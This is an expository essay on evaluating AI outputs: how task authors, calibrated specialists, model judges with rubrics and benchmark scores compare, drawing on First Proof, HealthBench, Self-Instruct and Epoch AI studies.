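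Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the organisers told them to count a revision as minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. The same test could separate a B from a C on the four-level scale. For example, a program with a misspelt variable would get a B if its author could be trusted to correct it unsupervised.

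The referees often found that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". A reader from another field would see twelve pages of careful mathematics, but the problem's author has probably spent days stuck on the hard step and will look for it first. Authorship can therefore help a grader judge correctness as well as intent.

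One problem was a variant of a question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For *First Proof* he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles whose edges stretch or shrink, so that his theorem would no longer apply directly. One system applied it directly anyway. Both halves of its answer were inadequate, and the editors rejected it. A grader who didn't know why the theorem failed for stretched triangles might have counted the citation as a strength.

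### What the referees knew that the authors did not

On another problem, the outside specialists knew more than the authors. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński asked whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists, and reported that finding an example had taken them several days. A referee pointed out that an expert who knew the work of Daniel Turetsky and others well enough could solve the problem in a few hours. Two of the AI solutions used arguments similar to ones in that literature without citing it, and all the referees asked for minor revisions because of the missing references.

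If the authors alone had graded these solutions, they might have overestimated how original the solutions were. An author knows one route to the answer extremely well, which can make other routes harder to see.

The referees on this problem mostly agreed. All three asked for minor revisions to one solution, and both referees of another asked for the same. A third solution, which tried to prove that no such structure exists, was rejected by both of its referees. On the remaining solution, one referee called it essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions to the wording, but this difference didn't affect whether it passed.

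### An author's interest in the result

Authors who test their own method, as Wang and colleagues did, want it to do well. Others may have a different personal interest, such as getting credit for their earlier work. One referee of an AI solution to the Möbius problem complained that two older papers on the subject were cited, yet "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was Schwartz's, so the referee was evidently the problem's author. The solution had reproduced his arguments, down to the letters in his diagrams.

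He had good reason to be annoyed, and a journal might well have rejected such a paper. But the organisers had told referees in advance never to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however bad the citations. The solution was correct, so it got minor revisions. Under that rule, his fair complaint about credit did not lower a grade that was mainly about correctness.

Hiding the systems' names protects against favouritism between them, and contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Neither measure prevents bias for or against AI in general. The referees knew that every solution they were grading came from a machine, so their opinion of AI could have made them harsher or more lenient towards all four systems. Mixing in some human solutions, as METR did with its maintainers, would have made this bias detectable. *First Proof*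 did have a referee check each human solution, but earlier and separately.

Another remedy is to have outside experts grade the author's tasks, as in *LaMini-LM*.

### Attachment to the reference answer

An author who has worked out one good answer may mark down other answers for being different. One *First Proof* problem starts with a set of weights that add up to 1, each selected independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the selected weights total at least p with probability at least p.

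Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, considered their main idea to be a link to an old conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system missed this link but proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, a family of values that appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every other p between 1/3 and 1. All three referees recommended minor revisions despite the missing idea, presumably because they judged the mathematics that was there.

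On a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof that differed from the authors' and impressed the referees. A grader who used the authors' proof as a checklist would have failed it.

Several steps can make authors less attached to their own solutions. A second specialist can check the reference before the test, as happened here, and some authors revised their solutions as a result. Authors can also write down their strategy and the problem's difficulty before they see any outputs, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that an unfamiliar answer has missed the point. It would also be easy to have graders enter a provisional grade before they open the reference answer. Any grade they lower after reading it deserves an explanation, since the reason might be a real error or just a difference in approach.

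### Few tasks and no second chance

Task authors produce few good tasks. *First Proof* estimates that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year. In the 2008 search study, gold judges covered only 33 topics, while bronze judges covered 50.

If a model succeeds on seven of ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 40% to 89%. Grading the same ten answers again would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. The best remedy is to recruit more authors and take a few tasks from each, which also reduces the influence of any one person's taste. Epoch AI's staff, for example, could supply tasks from different parts of their own work.

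When there are plenty of tasks but the authors have little time, they can grade a sample and let other specialists do the rest. Suppose specialists grade 1,000 outputs and accept 60%. The authors then regrade 100 of them, chosen at random. They accept 80% of those that the specialists had accepted and 10% of those that the specialists had rejected. The estimated share that the authors would accept overall is

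0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%

The standard error of this estimate is about 3.8 percentage points. If the authors had graded 100 outputs and nobody had graded the other 900, it would have been about 5.0. The specialists' grades therefore improve the estimate even though the two groups apply different standards.

The remaining objection is that an author's grading is hard to repeat, because authors forget what they wanted and a question that has appeared in public is no longer a fair test for new models. Others can still judge the old outputs again if the researchers kept them. *First Proof*'s organisers published the problems, both human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the reasons for each editorial decision. Another group of mathematicians could grade the same solutions, as Parry and colleagues re-judged passages from 2019 six years later.

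### Calibrating specialists

Before other specialists take over grading from the task authors, the researchers need to align everyone's standards without training them all to make the same mistakes. The procedure below combines methods from the search studies and *First Proof*. Its main stage is a calibration round, in which everyone grades the same outputs.

1. **The author explains the task before seeing any outputs.** The form that Wakeling and colleagues gave their participants works well for this. It asks what the person wants, why they want it, and what would or would not count as relevant. For a holiday-photo script, two sentences could establish that the date means the day the camera took the picture and that no file may be lost.

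2. **One or two specialists try out the guidelines on about a dozen outputs.** They look for cases the levels don't cover and for words such as "significant" that they interpret differently. The author then revises the guidelines, adding a practical test like the *First Proof* rule on minor revisions.

3. **All the specialists, and if possible the author, grade the same 30 or so outputs independently.** The set should include every level, several borderline cases and some fluent answers with serious errors. The researchers record all the grades before anybody discusses them. If two people agree on 80% of 30 outputs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so this round can expose misunderstandings but can't certify that one grader is better than another.

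4. **The researchers find out why people disagreed.** Parry and colleagues had their judges write down how they understood each query. For three topics, with low, middling and high agreement, they then asked half the judges to follow one such description and half to follow another. Calibration can use the same idea. If two graders agree once they have the same explanation of what the author wanted, the instruction was unclear. If they still disagree, each should point to the exact error or omission that decided the grade. A factual dispute then goes to a source or another specialist, and a difference in standards goes back into the guidelines.

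5. **The main grading starts with new outputs, and two people grade at least a sample of them.** Graders may ask one another technical questions, but they decide on their own grades, as the *First Proof* referees did. A third specialist settles cases where one person accepts an output and another doesn't. The researchers also slip in a few outputs from the calibration round to check whether anyone has become stricter or more lenient, and they calculate agreement from the original grades, before any were changed in discussion.

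## Can a language model with a rubric replace the specialist?

Even after specialists agree on written guidelines, they still have to read every output, which a model judge can do much more cheaply. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, reports that one yes-or-no judgement by a commercial model costs $0.0008 to $0.006. Its rubrics average 13 criteria, so grading a whole answer costs between one and eight cents. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals took over an hour on average to grade one comparison.

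A language model's low cost is only useful if its grades resemble a specialist's. How closely they match seems to depend mostly on how much of the specialist's knowledge is in the rubric.

### What the judge reads and returns

A model judge's prompt contains the instruction, the output and a question about the output, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric. The model writes its verdict as text, and a program extracts the grade.

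In HealthBench's method, which Hisada and colleagues translated into Japanese, physicians write a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors. The judge sees the conversation and a single criterion, then returns a short explanation and "true" or "false". If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". For a negative criterion, "true" means that the answer contains the error. A program then computes

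score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The judge never has to weigh a missing warning against a clear layout, because the physicians did so when they chose the points.

### A rubric for the holiday photos

The woman who wanted a script to sort her holiday photos, and her neighbour the software engineer, could write this rubric together:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
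| Sorts by the date the camera took the photo, not the date of copying | +5 |
| Puts photos with no recorded date in a separate folder | +3 |
| Explains how to run the script to someone who can't program | +2 |
| Can overwrite one photo with another of the same name | −8 |

The positive points add up to 10. A script whose only fault is that it can overwrite photos gets (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. A script whose only fault is that it sorts by the wrong date gets 5/10, or 0.5. Both would probably get a C on the four-level scale. The rubric penalizes overwriting more, which is reasonable because she can sort the photos again but may not be able to recover a lost one. FrontierCode's method would make the last criterion blocking and give the first script zero.

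The last criterion is the hardest to apply. Suppose the script moves each photo with Python's `os.replace`, which silently replaces any file of the same name. The judge has to know this, and also that two cameras may both produce a file called IMG_0001. The neighbour could put that knowledge into the rubric by rewriting the criterion as "moves a photo without first checking whether the folder already has a file of that name", which a judge can check by reading the code.

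The new wording would wrongly penalise a script that gives every photo a unique new name and so needs no check. The neighbour could add an exception, but would probably have to read several real scripts to notice that it was needed. Running the script on two photos with the same name would be even more reliable, so rubrics for code work best alongside tests.

### Why GPT-4 did better on averages

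In February 2024, Zhang and colleagues published *HELM Instruct*, an early comparison of human and model judges. Four models answered up to 100 instructions from each of seven test sets, including the Self-Instruct set. Two groups of screened workers, one from Mechanical Turk and one from the data-labelling company Scale AI, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, as did GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

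On single outputs, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings and at 0.56 with the Scale workers' ratings. Claude's correlations were 0.50 and 0.48. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings over each test set, GPT-4's correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90.

Averaging raises the correlation because random errors mostly cancel out. If two graders both perceive the true quality but make independent random errors of the same typical size, their correlation is

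r = V / (V + E/n)

Here V is the variance in true quality among the things being compared, E is the variance of a grader's errors on one output, and n is the number of outputs in each average. If V is 1.5 times E, r for single outputs is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Whole test sets differ less in quality than single outputs do, so suppose V falls to a twentieth, or 0.075E. Averaging 100 outputs reduces the error term to 0.01E, so r is 0.075/0.085, or 0.88.

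A researcher could therefore use GPT-4 to compare average scores over hundreds of outputs, but not to decide whether a single answer was good. Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent differences in strictness. Both model judges gave most outputs the full 5 for understandability, while people gave lower ratings more often, and both were harsher than people about conciseness. Correlation doesn't measure such differences.

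### Against dietitians, psychologists and other professionals

The workers in *HELM Instruct* were attentive laypeople. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 instructions in each field, the experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4's agreement with the experts was only about half as far above chance as the experts' agreement with one another.

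Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both figures by four points, or one instruction in 25, which could easily be chance.

Szymanski and colleagues also asked crowd workers to make the same choices, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time. They suspect this is because developers train models mostly on laypeople's preferences. A model that agrees with crowd workers may still be a poor substitute for a dietitian.

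One psychologist explained that an answer was harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts preferred advice that a client could easily follow.

Detailed guidelines did not solve the problem for models of that generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best of the four models without built-in reasoning averaged 69% accuracy. These four models scored over 80% on one of the two legal datasets and under 50% on the other. Two reasoning models rarely did better by a statistically significant margin.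 Labelling a text differs from grading an answer, but both require the model to apply a specialist's definitions.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5 to compare finished work such as reports and slides. It agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the professionals agreed with one another. They left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, owing to limits such as having no internet access and being able to run only Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the judge a full substitute for expert graders.

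*The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a study of automated research, compared a later judge, GPT-5.5, with experts on ten pairs of research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%. The experts' 58% agreement is also a low standard for a judge to beat.

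### Nine judges and the physicians' answer key

Medicine offers better evidence on current models. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged whether an answer met each criterion in its rubric, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The resulting answer key had 997 verdicts on 77 cases. Hisada and colleagues then tested nine judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

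They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". A judge that always gives the same verdict scores poorly on this measure. If half the criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" is right half the time, but its F1 scores are 0.67 and 0, which average 0.33.

| Compared with the answer key | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Second physician on each case | 0.898 |
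| First physician on each case | 0.858 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | 0.847 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 |

Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine judges exceeded the two physicians' agreement with each other, which was only 0.756, but this comparison favors the judges. Suppose two physicians are each right about 86% of the criteria and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, of the criteria. A judge that is right about 85% will match a perfect key more often than the physicians match each other, even though it is slightly less accurate than either of them.

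The table has the opposite bias and favors the physicians, because they helped to make the key. Where they agreed, the key usually recorded their shared verdict. The test suggests that the best judges were about as accurate as a single physician, but it can't show which was better.

Results on the original HealthBench are similar. OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against individual physicians' verdicts, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, reports 0.707 on a sample of the same data. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical models, reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians compared with their colleagues. These figures are lower than those in the table partly because individual physicians disagree, so no judge could match them all. However, on 52 cases that overlapped with their own, Hisada and colleagues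 found that no judge scored above 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728.

Judges that agree about equally well with physicians can still give different scores. All nine judges in the Japanese study were stricter than the key, and GPT-6.1-Sol's scores averaged 0.22 below it, on a scale where a perfect answer gets 1. *MeditronFO* found that its judge gave lower scores than OpenAI's on one part of HealthBench and higher scores on two others, so no single correction would make the two judges' scores comparable. Scores of 0.6 from one judge and 0.5 from another may therefore describe equally good models.

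### When the rubric contains the answer

The closest agreement comes from rubrics that leave the judge little to work out. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work with drawings, charts and scans. Experts spent three to eight hours on each task. They solved it themselves and wrote an average of 71 criteria, each stating the expected value or property. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, saw the finished files and the rubric but not the drawings or data the work was based on.

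In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-6 Luna agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria. The experts agreed with one another on 99.8%, far more than the physicians did, because checking whether a cell contains a stated number takes much less judgement than deciding whether advice is clear. At 96.2% agreement, the model would still differ from an expert on two or three criteria in a typical rubric.

Legal rubrics seem to fall in between. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that the judge Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589.

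A reference answer helps for the same reason. Without one, a judge has to solve a hard physics problem itself before it can grade another model's answer, and if it makes the same mistake as that model, it will approve the wrong answer. With the correct answer in the prompt, it only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this arrangement for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions. Open-ended work has no single correct answer to compare against, but an expert's version can still show the judge what good work looks like. *BRIDGE* (2026), which used Gemini 3 Pro to grade GDPval tasks without the experts' versions, calls the result at best a proxy for expert preferences.

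Omissions are especially difficult for a judge to detect without such help, because detecting them requires knowing what the answer should have included. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models could identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. It measured AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as less complete than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the models' scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to read over 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

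Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. The best of these judges, GPT-5 Mini, was a small model, and a stronger one might well do better. But a more detailed rubric did not make the judges better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The rubric therefore needs more than detail. It also has to specify what a complete answer to the particular question contains.

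### Length, position and family resemblance

Model judges also have biases unrelated to the subject. In pairwise comparisons, the order of the two outputs can affect the choice. The judge prompt in *WorkFactory* (2026), which describes a way of training agents for professional work, forbids favouring a submission "because of its position". This may help, but researchers can check this only by running each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, it should count as a tie. Grading each output separately avoids the problem, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, used this method.

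Length is harder to deal with. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, GPT-4's preferences closely followed the number of different tokens in the answers. A rubric prevents a judge from rewarding padding, but a long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. Hisada and colleagues tested two generations of a small Japanese model. The newer one's median answer was 1,060 characters, compared with 4,434 for the older one in its reasoning mode, and it met the completeness criteria about 25 percentage points less often. Some of the missing content was presumably important, but some patients would probably have preferred the shorter answers. Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

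Judges may also favour text from their own model or one like it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that judges recognise and prefer their own outputs, and later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 judge agreed less with experts on outputs from capable OpenAI models, and they suggest this bias as the reason.

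Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI judge to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI either, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence, because a biased judge could score a model too high and still rank it last. A better test would compare the judge's grades with experts' grades to see whether its errors differ between companies.

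A common remedy is to use judges from several companies. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, with three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each criterion has one judge, which grades it for every model, so all models face the same mixture of biases. This prevents one company's judge from determining the whole score, but it does not correct individual verdicts.

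Judges on a panel may all agree and still share an error. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on questions about culture. For task quality, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two more subjective rubrics, this fell to 58% and 66%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using any human grades made judges agree more with one another but no more with people. A researcher could easily mistake this for an improvement.

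### What the specialist still has to do

Models can draft much of a rubric. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 adapt HealthBench's criteria to Japan, citing Japanese sources, and specialists adopted its proposals for 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4%. Two other physicians then approved nearly all of the result. The physicians changed the points and removed redundant criteria. The model's prompt forbade it from doing either, so the study doesn't show whether it could have. It could only flag cases for human review. It flagged five, and in four of them a physician later deleted or revised the criterion.

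Someone still has to check the criteria, because a judge that faithfully applies a bad criterion produces a bad grade. One original HealthBench criterion gave 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix could not definitely cure migraines, though that statement is correct. Another rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient skip or split doses of an antidepressant and took away 10 for recommending such changes without a psychiatrist's advice.

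A criterion may also be right in one country and wrong in another. In one case, a user described acute chest pain, and the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models met this criterion, but 48 did once the rubric listed the Japanese number, 119. The original rubric was correct for Brazil, so only someone who knew where the patient lived could tell that it needed changing. Medical guidelines also change, so a physician has to review the rubric from time to time.

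Specialists also need to grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, so that researchers can measure the judge's errors. If the judge agrees with the specialists on 85% of 200 criteria, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more if many of the criteria concern the same few answers. The sample should resemble the outputs that the judge will grade later, including in language and difficulty. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), agreement with human graders was highest on the simplest of four question levels, so a sample of easy questions would have made the judges look too reliable. Researchers need to repeat this check whenever they change the judge, even if they only switch to a newer version of it.

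The specialist should spend some time reading whole answers without the rubric. The judge for AA-Briefcase can't open the sources that a submission cites, and its prompt limits it to checking that citations are present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation could pass. Similarly, the photo rubric would not penalise a script that uploaded the woman's holiday pictures to a public website. The neighbour would notice this at once and could add a criterion for it, and the judge could then look for the same fault in every other script.

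## Do human ratings and benchmark scores rank models the same way?

Running an automatic metric on a fixed set of tasks costs even less than using a model judge. If benchmark scores put models in the same order as human ratings, a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need graders. Wang and colleagues scored six models both ways in the Self-Instruct evaluation, so their results are useful for checking whether the two orders match.

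### Six models in two orders

The SuperNI benchmark has 119 tasks with 100 test items each. Each prompt contained the task definition and one item, without worked examples, and ROUGE-L compared the model's output with the reference answer. The last column below gives the share of acceptable outputs on the paper's own 252 instructions.

| Model | SuperNI, ROUGE-L | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
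| GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 6.8 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 37.9 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 63.9% |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 68.7% |
| GPT-3 tuned on SuperNI data | 49.5 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct and SuperNI data | 51.6 | 54.4% |

GPT-3 tuned on SuperNI's own training tasks scored 9.6 points higher than the Self-Instruct model on the benchmark but 22.6 points lower in the human grades. Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 are in the same order on both measures and 4 are in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. In the TREC search study, tau between system rankings from different judges was about 0.94.

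Each of the four reversals is between a model trained on SuperNI data and one that was not. The other four models rank in the same order on both measures, but some of that agreement could be chance. The Self-Instruct model is only 0.9 points behind InstructGPT-001 on the benchmark, and the 11,900 test items come from just 119 tasks. If the gap between the two models typically varied by 10 points from task to task, its standard error would be 10/√119, or about 0.9 points. The gap of 12 outputs in the human ratings could also be chance.

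The effect of training on SuperNI is clearest in the Self-Instruct model. Adding SuperNI data raised its benchmark score by 11.7 points but lowered its share of acceptable outputs by 9.5 percentage points. A developer looking only at the benchmark would have seen a large improvement.

### Practice on similar tasks

SuperNI's training and test tasks are different but come from the same collection. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the similar style and format of the instructions. The amount of training data can't explain the scores, since the researchers cut the SuperNI and T0 collections to 50,000 examples each, a size comparable to the Self-Instruct set.

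ROUGE-L scores depend heavily on format. Suppose the task is to label a film review as positive or negative, and the reference answer is "positive". The output "The review is positive" has four words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/(4 + 1), or 0.4, while "positive" alone scores 1. A model trained on similar tasks will probably have learned to give only the label, so it scores 0.6 higher without classifying the review any more accurately.

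Training on SuperNI data helped little with the Self-Instruct paper's own instructions, because practice in choosing categories is poor preparation for tasks such as writing a Jira ticket. The model tuned on SuperNI data got a D, meaning an irrelevant or invalid answer, for 68 of its 252 outputs (27%), compared with 25 for the Self-Instruct model.

Familiarity with the format even outweighed a large difference in model size. Tk-Instruct, an earlier model with 11 billion parameters that was trained on SuperNI, scored 46.0, while InstructGPT-001, with 175 billion, scored 40.8. The human graders did not rate Tk-Instruct, but few people would expect it to be the better assistant.

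The two tests used different tasks as well as different scoring methods, so the reversal doesn't prove that ROUGE-L and people disagree about the same outputs. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that ROUGE-L matched human ratings very well on SuperNI tasks with short answers, which suggests that the difference in tasks mainly caused the reversal. People could test this by grading a few hundred of the SuperNI outputs. If they also preferred the models tuned on SuperNI data, those models were better at that kind of task. A preference for the Self-Instruct model would mean that the ROUGE-L scores mostly reflected the format of the outputs.

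Untuned GPT-3 ranks last on both measures, in both cases partly because its outputs ran on too long. A correct one-word answer followed by 28 irrelevant words gets a ROUGE-L score of 2/30, or about 7 out of 100, which is close to GPT-3's average. T5-LM, another untuned model one-sixteenth the size, scored 25.7. So a good part of the Self-Instruct model's 33-point improvement over GPT-3 may come from learning to answer and then stop.

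Wang and colleagues left the two best models, InstructGPT-002 and 003, out of the SuperNI benchmark ranking because OpenAI had trained them on recent user data, which probably included the benchmark's test set. The newly written instructions didn't have this problem, and graders placed both models clearly ahead of the others on them.

### A few hundred instructions or 16,000

Human ratings also kept improving with more training data than benchmark scores did. Gains on SuperNI levelled off at a few hundred generated instructions, while the share of A's on the authors' instructions kept rising until about 16,000.

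Wang and colleagues seem right to suggest that this is because the generated data is unlike SuperNI's tasks. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to respond to an instruction and then stop, which is most of what an untuned model lacks on a classification task. Another ten thousand examples about emails, recipes and spreadsheets would add little there. Higher scores on SuperNI were possible, since models tuned on its own data reached about 50.

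A researcher who used the benchmark to decide when to stop generating data would have stopped at a few hundred instructions. This would have saved most of the $600 but lost much of the improvement in the human grades.

### 160 benchmarks and 2,104 people

SuperNI is only one benchmark. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about benchmarks in general. They studied four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. All four were trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, then refined with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences.

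Paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1, for a strong preference for Llama, to 7, for a strong preference for GPT-3.5. The scores therefore show how strongly annotators preferred one answer to the other, rather than rating each answer separately. The 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations included factual questions, code, recommendations and creative writing. Examples include a request for a minestrone recipe and a request to make a message about a parking space friendlier. At least three of the 2,104 annotators judged each comparison.

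Schaeffer and colleagues averaged these judgements into 55 scores per model, one for each area, category or subcategory of request. They then correlated each of the 55 scores with each of 160 benchmark scores across the four models. Most correlations were strongly positive.

Two groups of human ratings were exceptions. Ratings for safety, and for resisting attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules against such answers more easily, or that the safety benchmarks are not very good. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had no clear relation to most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because several of their benchmarks consist of open questions.

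### What four models can show

The 2,104 annotators make each model's human score precise, but the study covers only four models, so each of its correlations is based on four pairs of scores.

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r from n models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With four models the standard error is 1. An observed correlation of 0.9 then has a 95% interval from −0.45 to 0.998, so it is compatible with almost anything.

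Chance alone would not make so many of the correlations point the same way, but differences in model size could. The four models were built with the same recipe at four sizes, and larger models are usually better at most things. Any two measures that rise with size will rank the four in the same order, and their Pearson correlation will usually be high too. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98, even though the second accelerates. The memory needed to run each model would probably predict the human ratings about as well as many of the benchmarks do, but it would not help anyone choose between two models of the same size.

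Schaeffer and colleagues rank the benchmarks by how well they track human preferences. Exam questions on nutrition and human ageing come near the top, as does a test of whether a model follows instructions that go against its tendencies. The instruction test makes sense as a sign of a good assistant. But a benchmark's exact place in this list doesn't mean much, because four models can be ranked in only 24 ways. If 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about seven would match any given human ranking perfectly.

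They also report that the table of correlations has only three underlying dimensions, and interpret the main one as general ability. With four models, the table can't have more than three dimensions, even if the scores are random numbers. Pearson's correlation subtracts each measure's average, so the four adjusted scores add up to zero and any three of them determine the fourth.

Predicting a model's human ratings from its benchmark scores is a harder test. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a linear formula to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth's ratings, and repeated this for each model. Most of the predictions were close. But with about 150 benchmark scores and only three models, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, so the weights don't show which benchmarks matter. The researchers therefore avoid strong conclusions about individual benchmarks, and they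 warn that the results may not extend to other models. It would help to know how much better the formula predicts ratings than parameter count alone, and whether it works for a model from another company.

The study is still useful to a developer who trains models of several sizes with one recipe and wants to know whether the larger ones are better in ordinary conversation. Such models also share a style, so differences in style are unlikely to mislead graders the way they probably did with Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models.

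Self-Instruct is nearly the opposite experiment, comparing six models that all had 175 billion parameters but differed in their training after GPT-3's. Human ratings and benchmark scores ranked these models differently. The Tülu models that switched order had also been trained on different data. When people choose between models from different companies, the models' training usually differs much more than in either study.

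### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It also tests models on work its own staff do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains why. Benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to clean tasks with definite endings, while much real work is messy and open-ended. The paper proposes that people pick tasks they regularly do, have a model try them, and judge whether they would use the result.

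The article's example of a disappointing benchmark is GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts without any obvious effect on the economy. GDPval is an odd example of automatic scoring, because its main results come from professional graders. If the article is right about GDPval, using human graders doesn't help much when the tasks are tidier than the work they are supposed to represent.

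In one of the article's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter piece from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the article's author, who had set the task and graded the result, still preferred to rewrite the piece from scratch. That would be a C on the four-level scale.

In October 2026 Epoch made this kind of test more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Six models each had one attempt at every task. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and no human help.

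In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an output's score is the percentage of rubric items it met. The items are those Epoch would judge an employee on. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They were also close on the index, where GPT-6 Astra had 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166.

A month later, human ratings and benchmark scores did not rank the models the same way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record index score of 174 and that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But when Hong (2026) compared the two on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Taken at face value, these results show that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by several points on the index but did not improve on Epoch's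 tasks, while Fable improved on both.

Chance could account for some of the 17 points. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, whether the gap is statistically significant depends on how much it varies between tasks. If its standard deviation across tasks is 25 points, the standard error is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap is just significant. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error rises to about 10.6 points and the gap is no longer significant.

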